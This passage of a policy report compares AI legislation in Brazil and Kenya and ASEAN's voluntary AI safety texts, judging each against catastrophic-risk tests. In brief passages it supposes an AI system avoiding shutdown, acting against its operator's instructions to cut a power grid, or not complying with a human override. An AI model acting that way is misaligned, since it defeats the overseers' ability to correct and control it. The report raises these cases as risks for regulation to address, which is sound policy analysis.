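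Deputies have moved faster on narrower bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, which covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). It also approved a bill to apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use (Gazeta Digital, *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). Companies also had to follow strict rules from Brazil's electoral court during the 2026 campaign (Startupi). All of these measures deal with present harms. If the narrower bills pass first, deputies may feel less urgency about the general bill, the only one with rules for frontier developers.

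### Banned uses and high-risk duties

Most of the Senate text regulates how AI is used. Vilela, writing for a Brasília outlet, lists four levels of risk (excessive, high, medium and low) and gives two examples of banned systems: those that select and attack targets without human intervention, and those that predict crime. The text also bans AI that manipulates people into harming themselves or others, AI that helps produce sexual images of children, and social scoring by public bodies. It would let police use live facial recognition in public places only in listed cases.

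The ban on autonomous weapons would do little to address catastrophic risk, because the bill exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. The ban would mostly affect police forces and private buyers.

The high-risk category covers settings such as hiring, education, health care and the courts, as well as AI that manages traffic, water or electricity where a failure could endanger people. Organisations that supply or use such systems would have to assess the systems' impact and act to prevent biased results, and people affected by a decision could ask for an explanation and a human review. An electricity company would therefore have to consider what happens if its AI system fails. However, as is usual with rules based on how AI is used, this part of the bill does not require checks for dangerous capabilities in the model itself.

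### What Brazil took from the EU and what it changed

Brazil's Senate borrowed the structure of the EU's AI Act, with its banned uses, high-risk uses and separate rules for general-purpose AI, which is the part that countries copying the EU most easily leave out. The details differ, and three of the differences show senators making their own choices.

The first concerns predictions that a person will commit a crime, which the EU bans only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The Senate text omits "solely", so it would also ban systems that combine a person's traits with other evidence. Brazilian campaigners had long warned about racial bias in policing, and the stricter wording is closer to their concern than to the EU text.

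In a second change, on copyright, the Senate would require commercial developers, including frontier developers, to pay Brazilian authors, musicians and publishers for the use of their work. European law generally lets developers train models on published works unless the owners object. Senators were willing to go beyond European law when a domestic group asked them to, but no comparable group was asking for tests on biological weapons.

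The third matters most for catastrophic risk. The EU ties "systemic risk" to the high-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's preamble gives examples of risks to look for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and control problems when a model does not follow human intentions. The Senate defined systemic risk by a system's possible harm to fundamental rights, and included no computing threshold or similar list of examples.

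The Brazilian definition could still cover a disaster. Brazil's constitution protects life and health, so a regulator could reasonably treat an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen as a threat to fundamental rights. The industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais also notes that the bill's principles include full compensation for damage from systemic risks, whether or not anyone intended the use that caused it (FIEMG, 2025). But a regulator used to thinking about rights will probably look first for discrimination and disinformation, and a developer's lawyers could argue that the law doesn't require developers to address anything else.

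The Brazilian text would require a developer of general-purpose or generative AI to make a preliminary assessment of its system's risks. If it found systemic risk, it would have to document its tests, describe the risks it could not remove and publish a summary of the training data before selling the system in Brazil. A company could comply by recording that a serious risk remains, whereas European rules require developers to reduce the systemic risks they find. European rules also require developers to test their models adversarially, which means trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

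That would still be useful, because Brazilian officials would learn things they now have to take on trust. Developers already produce much of this documentation for the EU or California, so giving Brazil a copy would take them little extra work. The duties apply before a commercial launch, so officials could also ask questions while the company still wants something from them.

### Incident reports and the regulator

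The Senate text would require developers, distributors and organisations that use AI to report serious incidents. These include threats to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to property or the environment. If a model shut down part of the electricity network, the incident would qualify whether a criminal had directed the model or it had acted against its operator's instructions. The bill leaves the reporting deadline to later regulation, whereas California's SB 53 sets one in the law itself.

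Reports would go to a new National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA, in its Portuguese initials). Existing regulators would supervise their own sectors, such as banking and health, while the national data protection authority would coordinate them and cover activities that have no regulator. A frontier developer with a worrying test result could therefore report it to the data protection authority in Brazil, whereas under Malaysia's plans it might have no obvious ministry to tell.

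The authority may not know what to do with the report, because its staff are experts in personal data, not in biology or the behaviour of AI agents. The Senate gave SIA powers to request information and order audits but did not create a laboratory to test frontier models, so the regulator would mostly read companies' documents.

The maximum fine is 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) for each violation, or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil if that is less. A fine that small would not change a frontier developer's plans. The EU, by comparison, can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Brazil's power to suspend a system is a more serious threat, especially since its courts have already blocked foreign platforms that ignored their orders.

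### What Brazil's AI plan pays for

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024–2028 shows the government's priorities more clearly because it attaches sums to them. It includes about 23 billion reais in planned spending over the period, much of it from public funds and development loans.

| Part of the plan | Planned spending (reais) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation in companies | 13.79 billion | 60% |
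| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 billion | 25% |
| Public services | 1.76 billion | 8% |
| Training and public education | 1.15 billion | 5% |
| Short-term projects | 0.44 billion | 2% |
| Support for regulation and governance | 0.10 billion | 0.4% |

Brazil's AI plan assigns about 56 reais to infrastructure and development for every real it assigns to regulation and governance. The larger sum covers research, Brazilian language models and computing power, including a supercomputer meant to be among the most powerful in the world. Safety work gets only part of the smaller sum, which also pays for legal studies and guidance.

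Comparing Brazil's spending on computing and governance is a little unfair, since computers cost more than officials and a good evaluation team needs tens of millions of reais rather than billions. Brazil could also use the computers for safety work if it reserved time on them for testing open-weight models and hired people to run the tests. It could afford a small team with its budget of about 100 million reais for all governance work.

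### Kenya's strategy

The Government of Kenya published its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* in March 2025, with the goal of making the country Africa's leading centre for developing AI models. The strategy has three pillars (digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation) and four supporting themes (governance, skills, investment, and ethics and inclusion). Kenya had 22.7 million internet users in early 2024, about 41% of the population, so many Kenyans have had little chance to use AI.

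The government lists eight concerns about AI that it wants to address:

- lost jobs, particularly for young people
- unequal access between cities and the countryside
- misuse of personal data and "data colonialism" by large technology companies
- bias, surveillance and lack of public trust
- laws that cannot keep up with the technology
- dependence on foreign products, and the emigration of skilled workers
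- fairness and efficiency in public services
- the energy and environmental costs of AI

They do not include an AI system escaping human control or a mass-casualty attack. The closest passage is in the introduction, where the government names automated cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance as misuses of AI and promises frameworks to protect against them. "Automated cyberattacks" could mean anything from a phishing campaign to an attack on the power grid.

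These concerns came partly from Kenyans themselves. Officials and their partners gathered views through interviews, focus groups, town halls in the counties and an online survey, and the strategy groups the responses into themes. The process supports the view that governments put present harms first because their citizens do. It is weaker evidence of how citizens see severe risk, since people who come to a town hall to talk about jobs may never be asked about frontier models.

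Germany, the European Union, Canada and Britain also gave support, according to the acknowledgements. Britain and the EU have both worked hard on frontier safety, but the list of concerns does not include it, whether or not their officials raised it in Nairobi. These donors seem to have supported what the Kenyan government wanted to do, which does not fit the rule-taker view well.

The strategy calls for "agile" laws and for AI risk and safety mechanisms, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policies. But it is not legally binding, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy notes, so it cannot place duties on a developer or require anyone to report an incident. Its governance goals depend on later documents, beginning with a national AI policy.

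Kenya's government wants to address unsuitable foreign AI by building local models, which it argues would reflect Kenyan values and give the country more control over how AI affects it. This makes sense for tasks such as advising farmers in Swahili. But it would do little against catastrophic risk, because Kenyans would still be exposed to whatever the most capable foreign models can do, even if every Kenyan ministry used a local one.

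The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) comes closer to the problem of control. It observes that designers build agentic systems, which act with little supervision, to reduce human involvement, and that this makes their risks hard to mitigate. The review also treats Kenya's lack of suitable regulation mainly as a barrier to AI adoption. Both points are reasonable, but faster adoption of AI agents also means that more systems act with little supervision.

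### Kenya's AI bill

The legislation came from outside the government. Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026, which was published on 19 February. Two weeks earlier, the High Court had issued an order on an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality (iAfrica). The bill had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026).

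The bill would create an independent AI Commissioner, whom the president would appoint with parliament's approval. The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels, from minimal to unacceptable risk, and the minister would set the categories by regulation. High-risk systems are those used in sectors such as health, education, farming, finance, security and public administration. Capital FM's opinion article *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) describes the bill as partly modelled on the EU's AI Act, which is plausible given the four risk levels.

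The bill's drafters drew on Kenyan law as well as the EU's. In the text reproduced by the law firm Oraro, the clause on the new office's budget refers at one point to the wrong official, the "Data Commissioner", so the drafters evidently adapted it from Kenya's data protection law. They thus combined European risk levels with a Kenyan design for a regulator, as Acharya's account of how states adapt foreign norms would predict. They do not seem to have borrowed the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The bill defines generative AI, but mainly to regulate deepfakes and the use of people's faces and voices.

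Four provisions could still matter for severe risks.

Kenya's bill bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, which it describes as those that "pose severe threats", without saying what those threats are. A commissioner could recommend including models that give expert help with biological weapons, and the minister could then add them without going back to parliament, but an indifferent commissioner could leave them out. Lawyers at the firm Oraro worry that vague categories would confuse companies and suggest defining each one.

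The bill would require anyone who designs or deploys an AI system to let a qualified person intervene or override its outputs where decisions may affect rights, safety or the well-being of society. This goes further than asking an official to review a loan decision, because it applies to designers and covers safety. However, the bill assumes that the system will comply with an override and does not require anyone to test whether it does.

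Kenya's bill would let the commissioner enter premises, inspect systems and data, demand records, summon witnesses and carry out audits. These are strong powers over a bank in Nairobi, but they would be much harder to use against a developer with its servers in Virginia, and the bill does not specify how the commissioner would use them abroad.

Providers of high-risk systems would have to submit a compliance report every year and publish the parts that are not confidential. Because they would report annually rather than after each incident, the commissioner might not hear about a dangerous failure of a hospital's AI system for a year unless a patient complained.

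Another clause shows how hard it is to regulate AI use without regulating developers. It would require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep records of training datasets for at least five years. A Kenyan start-up that builds a medical chatbot on an American model could not comply, because the developer does not tell it what data the model was trained on. Taken literally, the rule would push start-ups towards models with published training data, or out of health care. Requiring developers to supply the information would solve the problem, but only if they complied.

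### Why a Senate committee rejected it

The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October 2026. In *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, Ngugi (2026) reports that the committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi also mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither is in the bill's clauses.

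The penalties explain the committee's concern. The most serious offences, which include deploying a high-risk system without a risk assessment, would carry a fine of up to five million shillings (about $40,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did not try to prevent it would also be guilty. The bill has no revenue threshold like California's, so it would burden small local companies most, although they are the least able to cause a catastrophe.

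Senators could have fixed this by amending the bill to exempt small companies, set fines as a share of revenue and apply the strictest duties only to the most capable models. The committee instead recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill, arguing that legislation should wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The full Senate makes the final decision, but a private member's bill has poor prospects when the responsible committee opposes it, and Kenya's general election in August 2027 leaves little time to revive it.

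Waiting for a policy before making laws is reasonable if the policy arrives soon. Kenya's government had already listed an AI policy among the early milestones of its AI strategy in March 2025. Until that policy is finished and parliament has passed a law based on it, Kenya will rely on general laws such as the Data Protection Act of 2019.

Cybersecurity policy may move faster, as in Indonesia. In early December, a Kenyan government technical committee proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*). Kenya's 2018 cybercrime law already requires operators of computer systems to report attacks to a national committee within 24 hours. If the new framework also required them to say whether AI was involved, Kenya would have a basic form of AI incident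 reporting without passing an AI law. That system would not cover accidents and failures that involved no attacker.

### Kenyan research on catastrophic risk

Kenya has researchers who work on the risks that its strategy doesn't list. The ILINA Program in Nairobi, which the legal scholar Cecil Abungu has led, trains young African researchers and studies the safety and governance of advanced AI. Abungu and other researchers connected with the programme wrote *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* with a co-author from CIGI, the Canadian think tank that published it. They reject the idea that frontier AI is a concern only for rich countries.

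In the debate between the three views, ILINA is evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophic risk is simply a foreign import. Its Kenyan researchers are developing the argument from the position of countries that do not build the models. The programme also supplies the local expertise that Kenya's government says it lacks. The African Union complained that African experts often join global AI debates only after moving abroad, and a research group in Nairobi gives some of them a reason to stay.

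This research has had little visible influence on policy. If policymakers had used it, they would probably have included a clause on highly capable models, a plan to test them, or at least a mention of severe risk among the government's main concerns. Kenya's bill has no such clause, and the strategy's eight concerns do not include severe risk. The Senate committee's objections were about the costs to start-ups. Researchers may have more success with the national policy. Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, published in a national newspaper, covers the work on that policy alongside the 2026 international AI safety report.

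Kenya could use this expertise on the advisory committee proposed in the bill. The committee would have included officials for technology, data protection and science, experts on ethics and human rights, and people from county governments, business and civil society. It had no seat for anyone working on cybersecurity, public health emergencies or severe AI risk. Adding such a seat would cost almost nothing. ILINA's researchers could also help Kenya fill its seat in the international network of AI safety institutes with people who know the subject.

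### How the two bills do on the five tests

The table applies the tests to Brazil's bill as the Senate passed it in December 2024 and to Kenya's as its sponsor published it in February 2026. The Chamber of Deputies may still change the Brazilian text, and the Kenyan bill may never reach a final vote.

| Test | Brazil: PL 2338/2023 | Kenya: AI Bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control | No | No, but requires a human override |
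| Names mass-casualty misuse | Partly, through a limited ban on autonomous weapons | No, though a ban on "severe threats" could be read to include it |
| Places duties on model developers | Yes, for general-purpose and generative AI | Partly; covers developers that sell their own systems, mostly for high-risk uses |
| Creates a testing body | No, but creates a system of regulators with audit powers | Partly; a commissioner would assess and audit systems |
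| Requires incident reports | Yes | No, only annual compliance reports |

Brazil does best on the tests of legal duties and worst on the tests of naming the danger. Malaysia is the opposite, because its minister described loss of control to parliament but has announced no clause that deals with it. Brazil's approach is probably more useful if the bill becomes law, because companies would have to obey a duty to report regardless of which risks the drafters had in mind. But nobody has told the future regulator to look for loss of control or biological misuse, and a regulator with a small staff will spend its time on what the law mentions.

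Kenya's partial passes depend heavily on who becomes commissioner. With a good budget and a few technical experts, the commissioner's office could turn the vague ban on severe threats into an enforceable rule. If it had neither, it would spend its time on routine work such as registering chatbots.

### What a bill adds to a strategy

Bills provoke more disagreement than strategies because they have to settle details. Participants at the Kenyan government's two workshops to validate its strategy were "largely in agreement". The strategy dealt with skills, data and inclusion, which few people oppose. Kenya's bill specified who would be fined and who could go to prison, and a Senate committee turned against it within months. In Brazil, the Senate received almost 200 amendments to its bill, and technology companies lobbied against particular clauses that they expected to cost them money.

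The conflict is useful even when it delays a law. Brazilian deputies who worry about frontier AI can propose an amendment that adds loss of control and biological weapons to the definition of systemic risk, without having to persuade the government to begin a new policy. Companies would then have to explain why they opposed the amendment. A Kenyan senator with the same worry has nothing so definite to amend once the bill is gone. The senator would have to wait for the policy, then for a government bill, and hope that both covered the subject.

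A ministry can act on a strategy without waiting for parliament, for example by hiring staff, buying computers or paying a university to test models in Swahili. The supercomputer in Brazil's plan likewise does not depend on the Chamber passing PL 2338/2023. But neither government can use a plan or strategy to force an unwilling company to hand over a test result. Brazil cannot yet do so under an AI law either, so the two countries will remain in the same position on this point until the Chamber votes.

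## Does ASEAN make common rules on AI safety?

ASEAN's 11 members share principles on AI safety, but they have no common rules for the companies that develop frontier models. They have issued voluntary guidance since 2024, and in October 2025 their leaders agreed to create a safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE. The one binding agreement that covers AI, which their ministers signed in November 2026, is mainly about digital trade.

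A common ASEAN rule would be harder for developers to ignore than a national one, because it would cover 680 million people, compared with 36 million in Malaysia alone. It would also spare small ministries the work of drafting their own rules. But every member would have to accept it, and the members differ enormously in wealth, politics and technical skill.

### How ASEAN decides

The ASEAN Charter, which took effect in 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus. Members normally negotiate until nobody objects, instead of voting. The Charter also commits them not to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

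Suppose Malaysia proposed requiring developers to share their safety test results with ASEAN before offering a frontier model in the region. Laos might object that it has nobody to read the results. Singapore, where many foreign technology companies have regional offices, might worry about losing investment. Either country could block the proposal, so ASEAN would probably only encourage developers to share their results.

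Enforcement would be difficult too. ASEAN has no body like the European Commission to investigate or fine developers, so each member would have to apply the rule itself. ASEAN's principle of non-interference makes governments reluctant to criticise a neighbour that fails to do so. The Charter refers serious breaches to the leaders' summit, but the leaders also decide by consensus, so the accused country could block a decision against it.

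ASEAN can still make binding agreements, as it did for its nuclear-weapon-free zone, but such agreements sometimes achieve little. In 2002, members signed a treaty on smoke from forest fires, but Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, ratified it only in 2014, and in 2015 the region had one of its worst episodes of haze. Such a treaty does little until the states that cause the problem join and enforce it. For frontier AI, those states are the United States and China, which cannot join ASEAN.

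The Charter lets some members go ahead with economic commitments while others join later, provided all members consent. Commitments on AI could qualify, since ASEAN treats AI largely as an economic subject. *ASEAN’s AI Strategy and guidance for Member Countries* (Superamanian, 2026), a presentation from the economic department of the ASEAN Secretariat, cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that AI could add 10% to 18% to the region's GDP by 2030.

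### The guides and the Roadmap

ASEAN's digital ministers approved their first common text on AI, the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in February 2024. It is for organisations that design, develop or deploy what Superamanian calls "traditional AI", which in practice means systems that classify or predict rather than generate text and images. Under its seven principles, AI systems should be fair, safe and reliable, and should serve people's interests. Their operators should protect personal data, be able to explain how the systems work, and take responsibility for the results.

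The practical advice has four parts. A bank that followed it would make someone responsible for its loan-scoring system, decide how closely staff should supervise the system, manage its data and performance, and explain it to customers. A framework that Singapore first published in 2019 has the same four parts. ASEAN's members therefore seem to have borrowed mainly from Singapore rather than the EU, although they also took comments from the EU, the United States, China and industry.

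ChatGPT had been available for more than a year when ministers approved the Guide. They addressed generative AI in an expanded guide in early 2025. It covers risks such as deepfakes and false answers, and recommends incident reporting and testing. Updating a voluntary text in about a year is quick for an international organisation.

In January 2025 the ministers also endorsed the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap, which runs to 2030. It gives each government step-by-step guidance on which measures to take first, since a ministry in Cambodia may need a data protection office before it can consider testing models. A working group of officials, which ASEAN set up in March 2024 on the Guide's recommendation, discusses how to put this guidance into practice.

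The Guide and the Roadmap are sensible for a bank that rents an AI model, but the bank cannot tell whether that model would help someone make a pathogen. The expanded guide comes closer to addressing this risk, because companies that train generative models can also follow its advice on testing. The advice is voluntary, and ASEAN does not ask these companies to report whether they follow it.

### What ASEAN AI SAFE is for

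ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration on AI SAFE at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its opening line pairs the "significant potential" of AI with the need to mitigate its risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, the fullest public summary, is written for civil society groups and lists the risks as misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity. "Cross-border harms" could include an AI-assisted attack on several countries' power grids, but the summary does not mention one.

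According to CADE, the network's functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help members develop safeguards. It would support the working group and the senior officials who prepare the digital ministers' meetings. Civil society, universities, companies and foreign partners could take part. Participation is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration includes a commitment to respect national sovereignty.

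Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and carried out the feasibility study. It also offered to host a permanent secretariat, as MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) reports on behalf of the digital ministry. In January 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026).

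It is less clear who would direct the secretariat. None of these three accounts mentions a governing council. The leaders left the operating rules and a "sustainable funding model" to the digital ministers, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal. As host, Malaysia will presumably pay part of the cost, but the official announcements include no budget.

The budget will largely determine what the network can do. Five officials with a travel allowance could run workshops and circulate research. Testing whether frontier models refuse dangerous requests in Thai, Khmer and Vietnamese would take engineers, computers and, for closed models, help from the developers.

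The table applies the five tests to the texts ASEAN had adopted by the end of 2025. The results for the first two are based on how ASEAN officials and CADE describe the texts. A passing mention of a severe risk in one of the longer texts would not change the overall result much, because no government or company would have to act on it.

| Test | The two guides and the Roadmap | AI SAFE declaration |
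|---|---|---|
| Names loss of control | Not among the subjects officials describe; the 2024 Guide covers human involvement in decisions | Not among the risks CADE lists |
| Names mass-casualty misuse | Not among the subjects officials describe | Not among the risks CADE lists |
| Places duties on model developers | No, voluntary advice only | No |
| Creates a testing body | No | No, but creates a network that could coordinate research |
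| Requires incident reports | No, but the generative AI guide recommends them | No |

ASEAN's texts are weaker than Brazil's bill or Malaysia's plans, as one would expect given that 11 governments had to accept them. This fits the regional blind spot that Chua and colleagues found.

### Whether AI SAFE has started work

Since the summit, the announced date for establishing the network has moved towards the end of 2026. In January the digital ministers endorsed the declaration, but Bernama's report of their meeting mentions no operating rules or funding. In March Superamanian expected ASEAN to establish the network in 2026. By May the date was "late this year", according to ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, in *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center* (2026). In July Kao again promised that ASEAN would formally establish the network within the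 year.

Governments have agreed to create the AI SAFE network, but it may not be operating yet. Public reports had not confirmed a launch by early December 2026. The digital ministers must approve Malaysia's proposal, and they have met in January or February in each of the past three years. If they wait for their next regular meeting, the network will miss its deadline.

A delay of a few months would be normal for a new international body. It would matter more if AI SAFE turned out to be a low priority. When the Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026, its main AI project was a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI.

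### Whether ASEAN thinks AI must not surpass humans

In Shanghai on 18 July 2026, the secretary-general made a much stronger statement than any in the guides. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, Kao (2026) said that, despite differing national interests, there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans".

Kao's statement is already out of date if taken literally, since chess programs surpassed people decades ago. Kao may have meant that nobody should build AI that exceeds human abilities in general. That would limit what developers may create, much like the treaty against superintelligence that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, and would be a remarkable position for ASEAN to hold.

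No ASEAN text described here limits how capable AI may be. The nearest is ASEAN's *JS on Cooperation in the Field of AI in the Defence Sector*, which the region's defence ministers adopted in February 2025. It commits them to ensuring that accountability and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". This keeps humans answerable for decisions, but an army could comply while using a system far more capable than its officers. The digital ministers' principle of human-centricity somewhat supports the idea that AI should not replace people, but it does not support a limit on AI's abilities.

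In a speech in Beijing two months earlier, however, Kao urged ASEAN and China to "move beyond the issue of AI governance principles" and concentrate on deploying and developing AI at scale. Kao suggested that AI SAFE could help through cooperation on regulatory sandboxes, which would test whether models comply with the rules and "reduce policy risks". This would use a safety network to aid adoption, which is reasonable but has little to do with keeping AI below human level.

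The secretary-general represents ASEAN abroad but cannot make policy for its members. It's unclear whether the "shared consensus" was among ASEAN's members or among governments generally. The remark could still help a member propose a norm on loss of control, because its diplomats could quote ASEAN's most senior official. Malaysia would be the obvious candidate, given what Gobind has told its parliament about systems that avoid shutdown.

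### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN's trade ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) describes it as the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI. Talks began in September 2023 and were due to finish by the end of 2025, but officials settled the last issues in May 2026.

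DEFA's AI requirements are uncertain because its text was still unpublished the day after the signing, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), which compared the official and press accounts. Even the two news agencies that covered the trade minister's speech listed different subjects.

The best indication is the negotiating brief, in which ASEAN (2023) put AI under "cooperation on emerging topics" and aimed to set up mechanisms for regulators to work together on standards and rules. The Secretariat used almost the same words in March 2026. If the wording survived, governments now have a binding duty to cooperate on AI regulation, but developers have no duties. Calling this "common rules" on AI would be an overstatement, because governments could comply fully by having officials meet every year to compare their AI laws, without anyone testing a frontier model.

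*Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, from ERIA, a research institute that advises the region's governments, argues for including AI commitments in DEFA because national policies are so fragmented, and counts only six members with explicit AI strategies. Analysts quoted in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) thought the real measure of DEFA's success would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI.

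The first projects are likely to be outside AI. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, named digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents as possible priorities, Cepeda reports. Gan also explained that countries that are ready can start an initiative and let others join later, so ASEAN does not have to move at the pace of its slowest member. Malaysia, Singapore and Viet Nam could use the same approach to recognise one another's AI safety tests, if the chapter on AI allows such initiatives.

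Singapore's trade ministry expects DEFA to enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be in mid-May 2027. But a Philippine official told BusinessWorld in March that the agreement would need approval in each country and ratification in the Philippines. Even if the agreement starts on time, a slow parliament could therefore delay when it takes effect for some members.

Liang (2026), in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*, reports that campaigners asked ASEAN to release the text of DEFA and to protect members' freedom to regulate. Other digital trade agreements give some basis for their concern. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a company's source code or algorithms as a condition of selling its software, with an exception for specific investigations. A similar clause in DEFA could make it harder for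 Malaysia's planned safety institute to inspect a model before release. Such clauses usually protect only companies from the countries that signed, so an American developer might not benefit. ASEAN has not published the text, so it is impossible to say whether DEFA contains such a clause.

### What Japan and Australia offer

Two richer neighbours announced AI safety packages at the November summits, both with few details. On 16 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, offered a digital cooperation package that would reduce regulatory barriers, develop AI safety standards and train workers. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) reports that he said little about how Australia would fund the package or carry it out. The next day Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, in response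 to new dangers from AI's rapid development. *ASEAN* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, reports the partnership but does not describe its contents.

Japan's earlier work with ASEAN gives a better idea of what Japan wants. The ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' *Joint Statement on Promoting Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a January meeting in Hanoi, set out several projects. One is a programme on AI governance and safety testing, in which Japanese experts and ASEAN's working group would develop benchmarks and evaluation methods. Another would train people for AI SAFE. A third would map the Hiroshima Process code of conduct onto ASEAN's guide to generative AI.

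The third project would bring in an outside standard most directly. The G7, a group of rich democracies with no Southeast Asian members, agreed the Hiroshima code in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. The code is voluntary and lists risks for organisations that develop advanced AI to consider, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves.

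Mapping two texts means comparing them clause by clause. Officials who did this carefully would find that the G7 code addresses developers and severe risks much more directly than the ASEAN guide does. They could then fill the gaps, or just record that both texts mention safety. If they filled the gaps, ASEAN would be adopting a standard it had no part in writing, but one that covers what its own texts leave out.

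Australia's offer could go further because of the AI standards its government plans at home. According to The Queenslander, the government has promised to introduce them in parliament in early 2027, and they would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and to maintain security controls throughout development. A similar regional standard would be a model-based rule and would pass the third of the five tests if members made it compulsory. Australia is promoting these standards in the region before introducing them in its parliament.

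Whether this makes ASEAN a rule-taker depends on how much choice it has. It has possible partners besides Japan and Australia. On 16 November Malaysia also called for closer work with China on AI governance frameworks and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). A group with several offers can compare them and refuse the parts it dislikes. The ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers speak of making their frameworks "interoperable", which leaves ASEAN's own texts in place.

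The greater risk is that ASEAN accepts whatever comes with outside money and staff. If AI SAFE has a small budget and Japan pays for its testing programme, Japanese priorities will probably shape the tests. This would do little harm, and perhaps some good, if Japan concentrated on dangerous capabilities. A future donor that preferred to leave its own country's models out of the testing would be more of a problem.

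### Whether voluntary rules change anything

Supporters of soft rules can argue that ASEAN's realistic alternative is often no rule. Singapore has companies and officials who can test AI models, while several other members lack an AI strategy. Governments that would reject a binding law for all 11 members can accept a guide and use the parts they are ready for. Guidance is also faster to produce. DEFA took more than three years from the start of talks to signature, and a treaty on frontier AI that took as long would describe models no longer in use.

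Voluntary texts also leave members free to pass binding laws without waiting for their neighbours. Viet Nam passed an AI law in December 2025, and Malaysia is drafting one. This is evidence that voluntary rules do not prevent binding ones, but it does not show that they lead to them, because both countries could also draw on the EU's AI Act and other foreign laws.

One argument that ASEAN does not make common rules is that few people would notice if a company ignored its guides. Superamanian describes the principles of the 2024 Guide in detail but gives no figure for how many organisations follow it. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard, a principle such as safety is too vague for anyone to recognise a breach. ASEAN's commitment to non-interference also discourages its governments from publicising one. A bank may still follow the Guide to reassure its customers, but a frontier developer in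 California, which answers to American regulators and investors, has much less reason to do so.

A voluntary network can share what each country learns about AI incidents, pool testers and warn neighbours of an attack, because these tasks mostly require trust and some staff. Obtaining unpublished test results from a developer that does not want to share them requires legal power, which AI SAFE will not have. A binding ASEAN treaty would provide that power only if members then passed national laws and enforced them, and the history of the haze agreement gives reason to doubt that they would.

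Incident reporting would be an easy way to test how much the voluntary approach can achieve. Malaysia plans a reporting system, and ASEAN's guide to generative AI already recommends the practice. The secretariat in Kuala Lumpur could write a single form for serious AI failures, invite hospitals, banks and developers in willing countries to use it, and publish how many reports it received from each group. If the hospitals reported and the developers did not, governments that want binding rules would have specific evidence to show the others.

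## What has taking part in summits, safety institutes and the UN achieved?

Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya have signed most of the main summit statements on AI since 2023, and Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Malaysia has signed none of the statements, although its digital minister has been more specific about loss of control than leaders in the other three countries. Taking part has produced few visible results on catastrophic risk. The best-documented initiative from any of the four is a UN network for AI training and resources, which Kenya started with Saudi Arabia.

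Signatures and speeches are weak evidence of influence. A stricter test is whether a middle-income country originated a particular clause or institution. This test misses some influence, because governments rarely publish negotiating drafts and a diplomat may get a sentence deleted without outsiders knowing. But a state that wants to spread a norm eventually has to propose it openly, which leaves a record.

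### Who signed at the four summits

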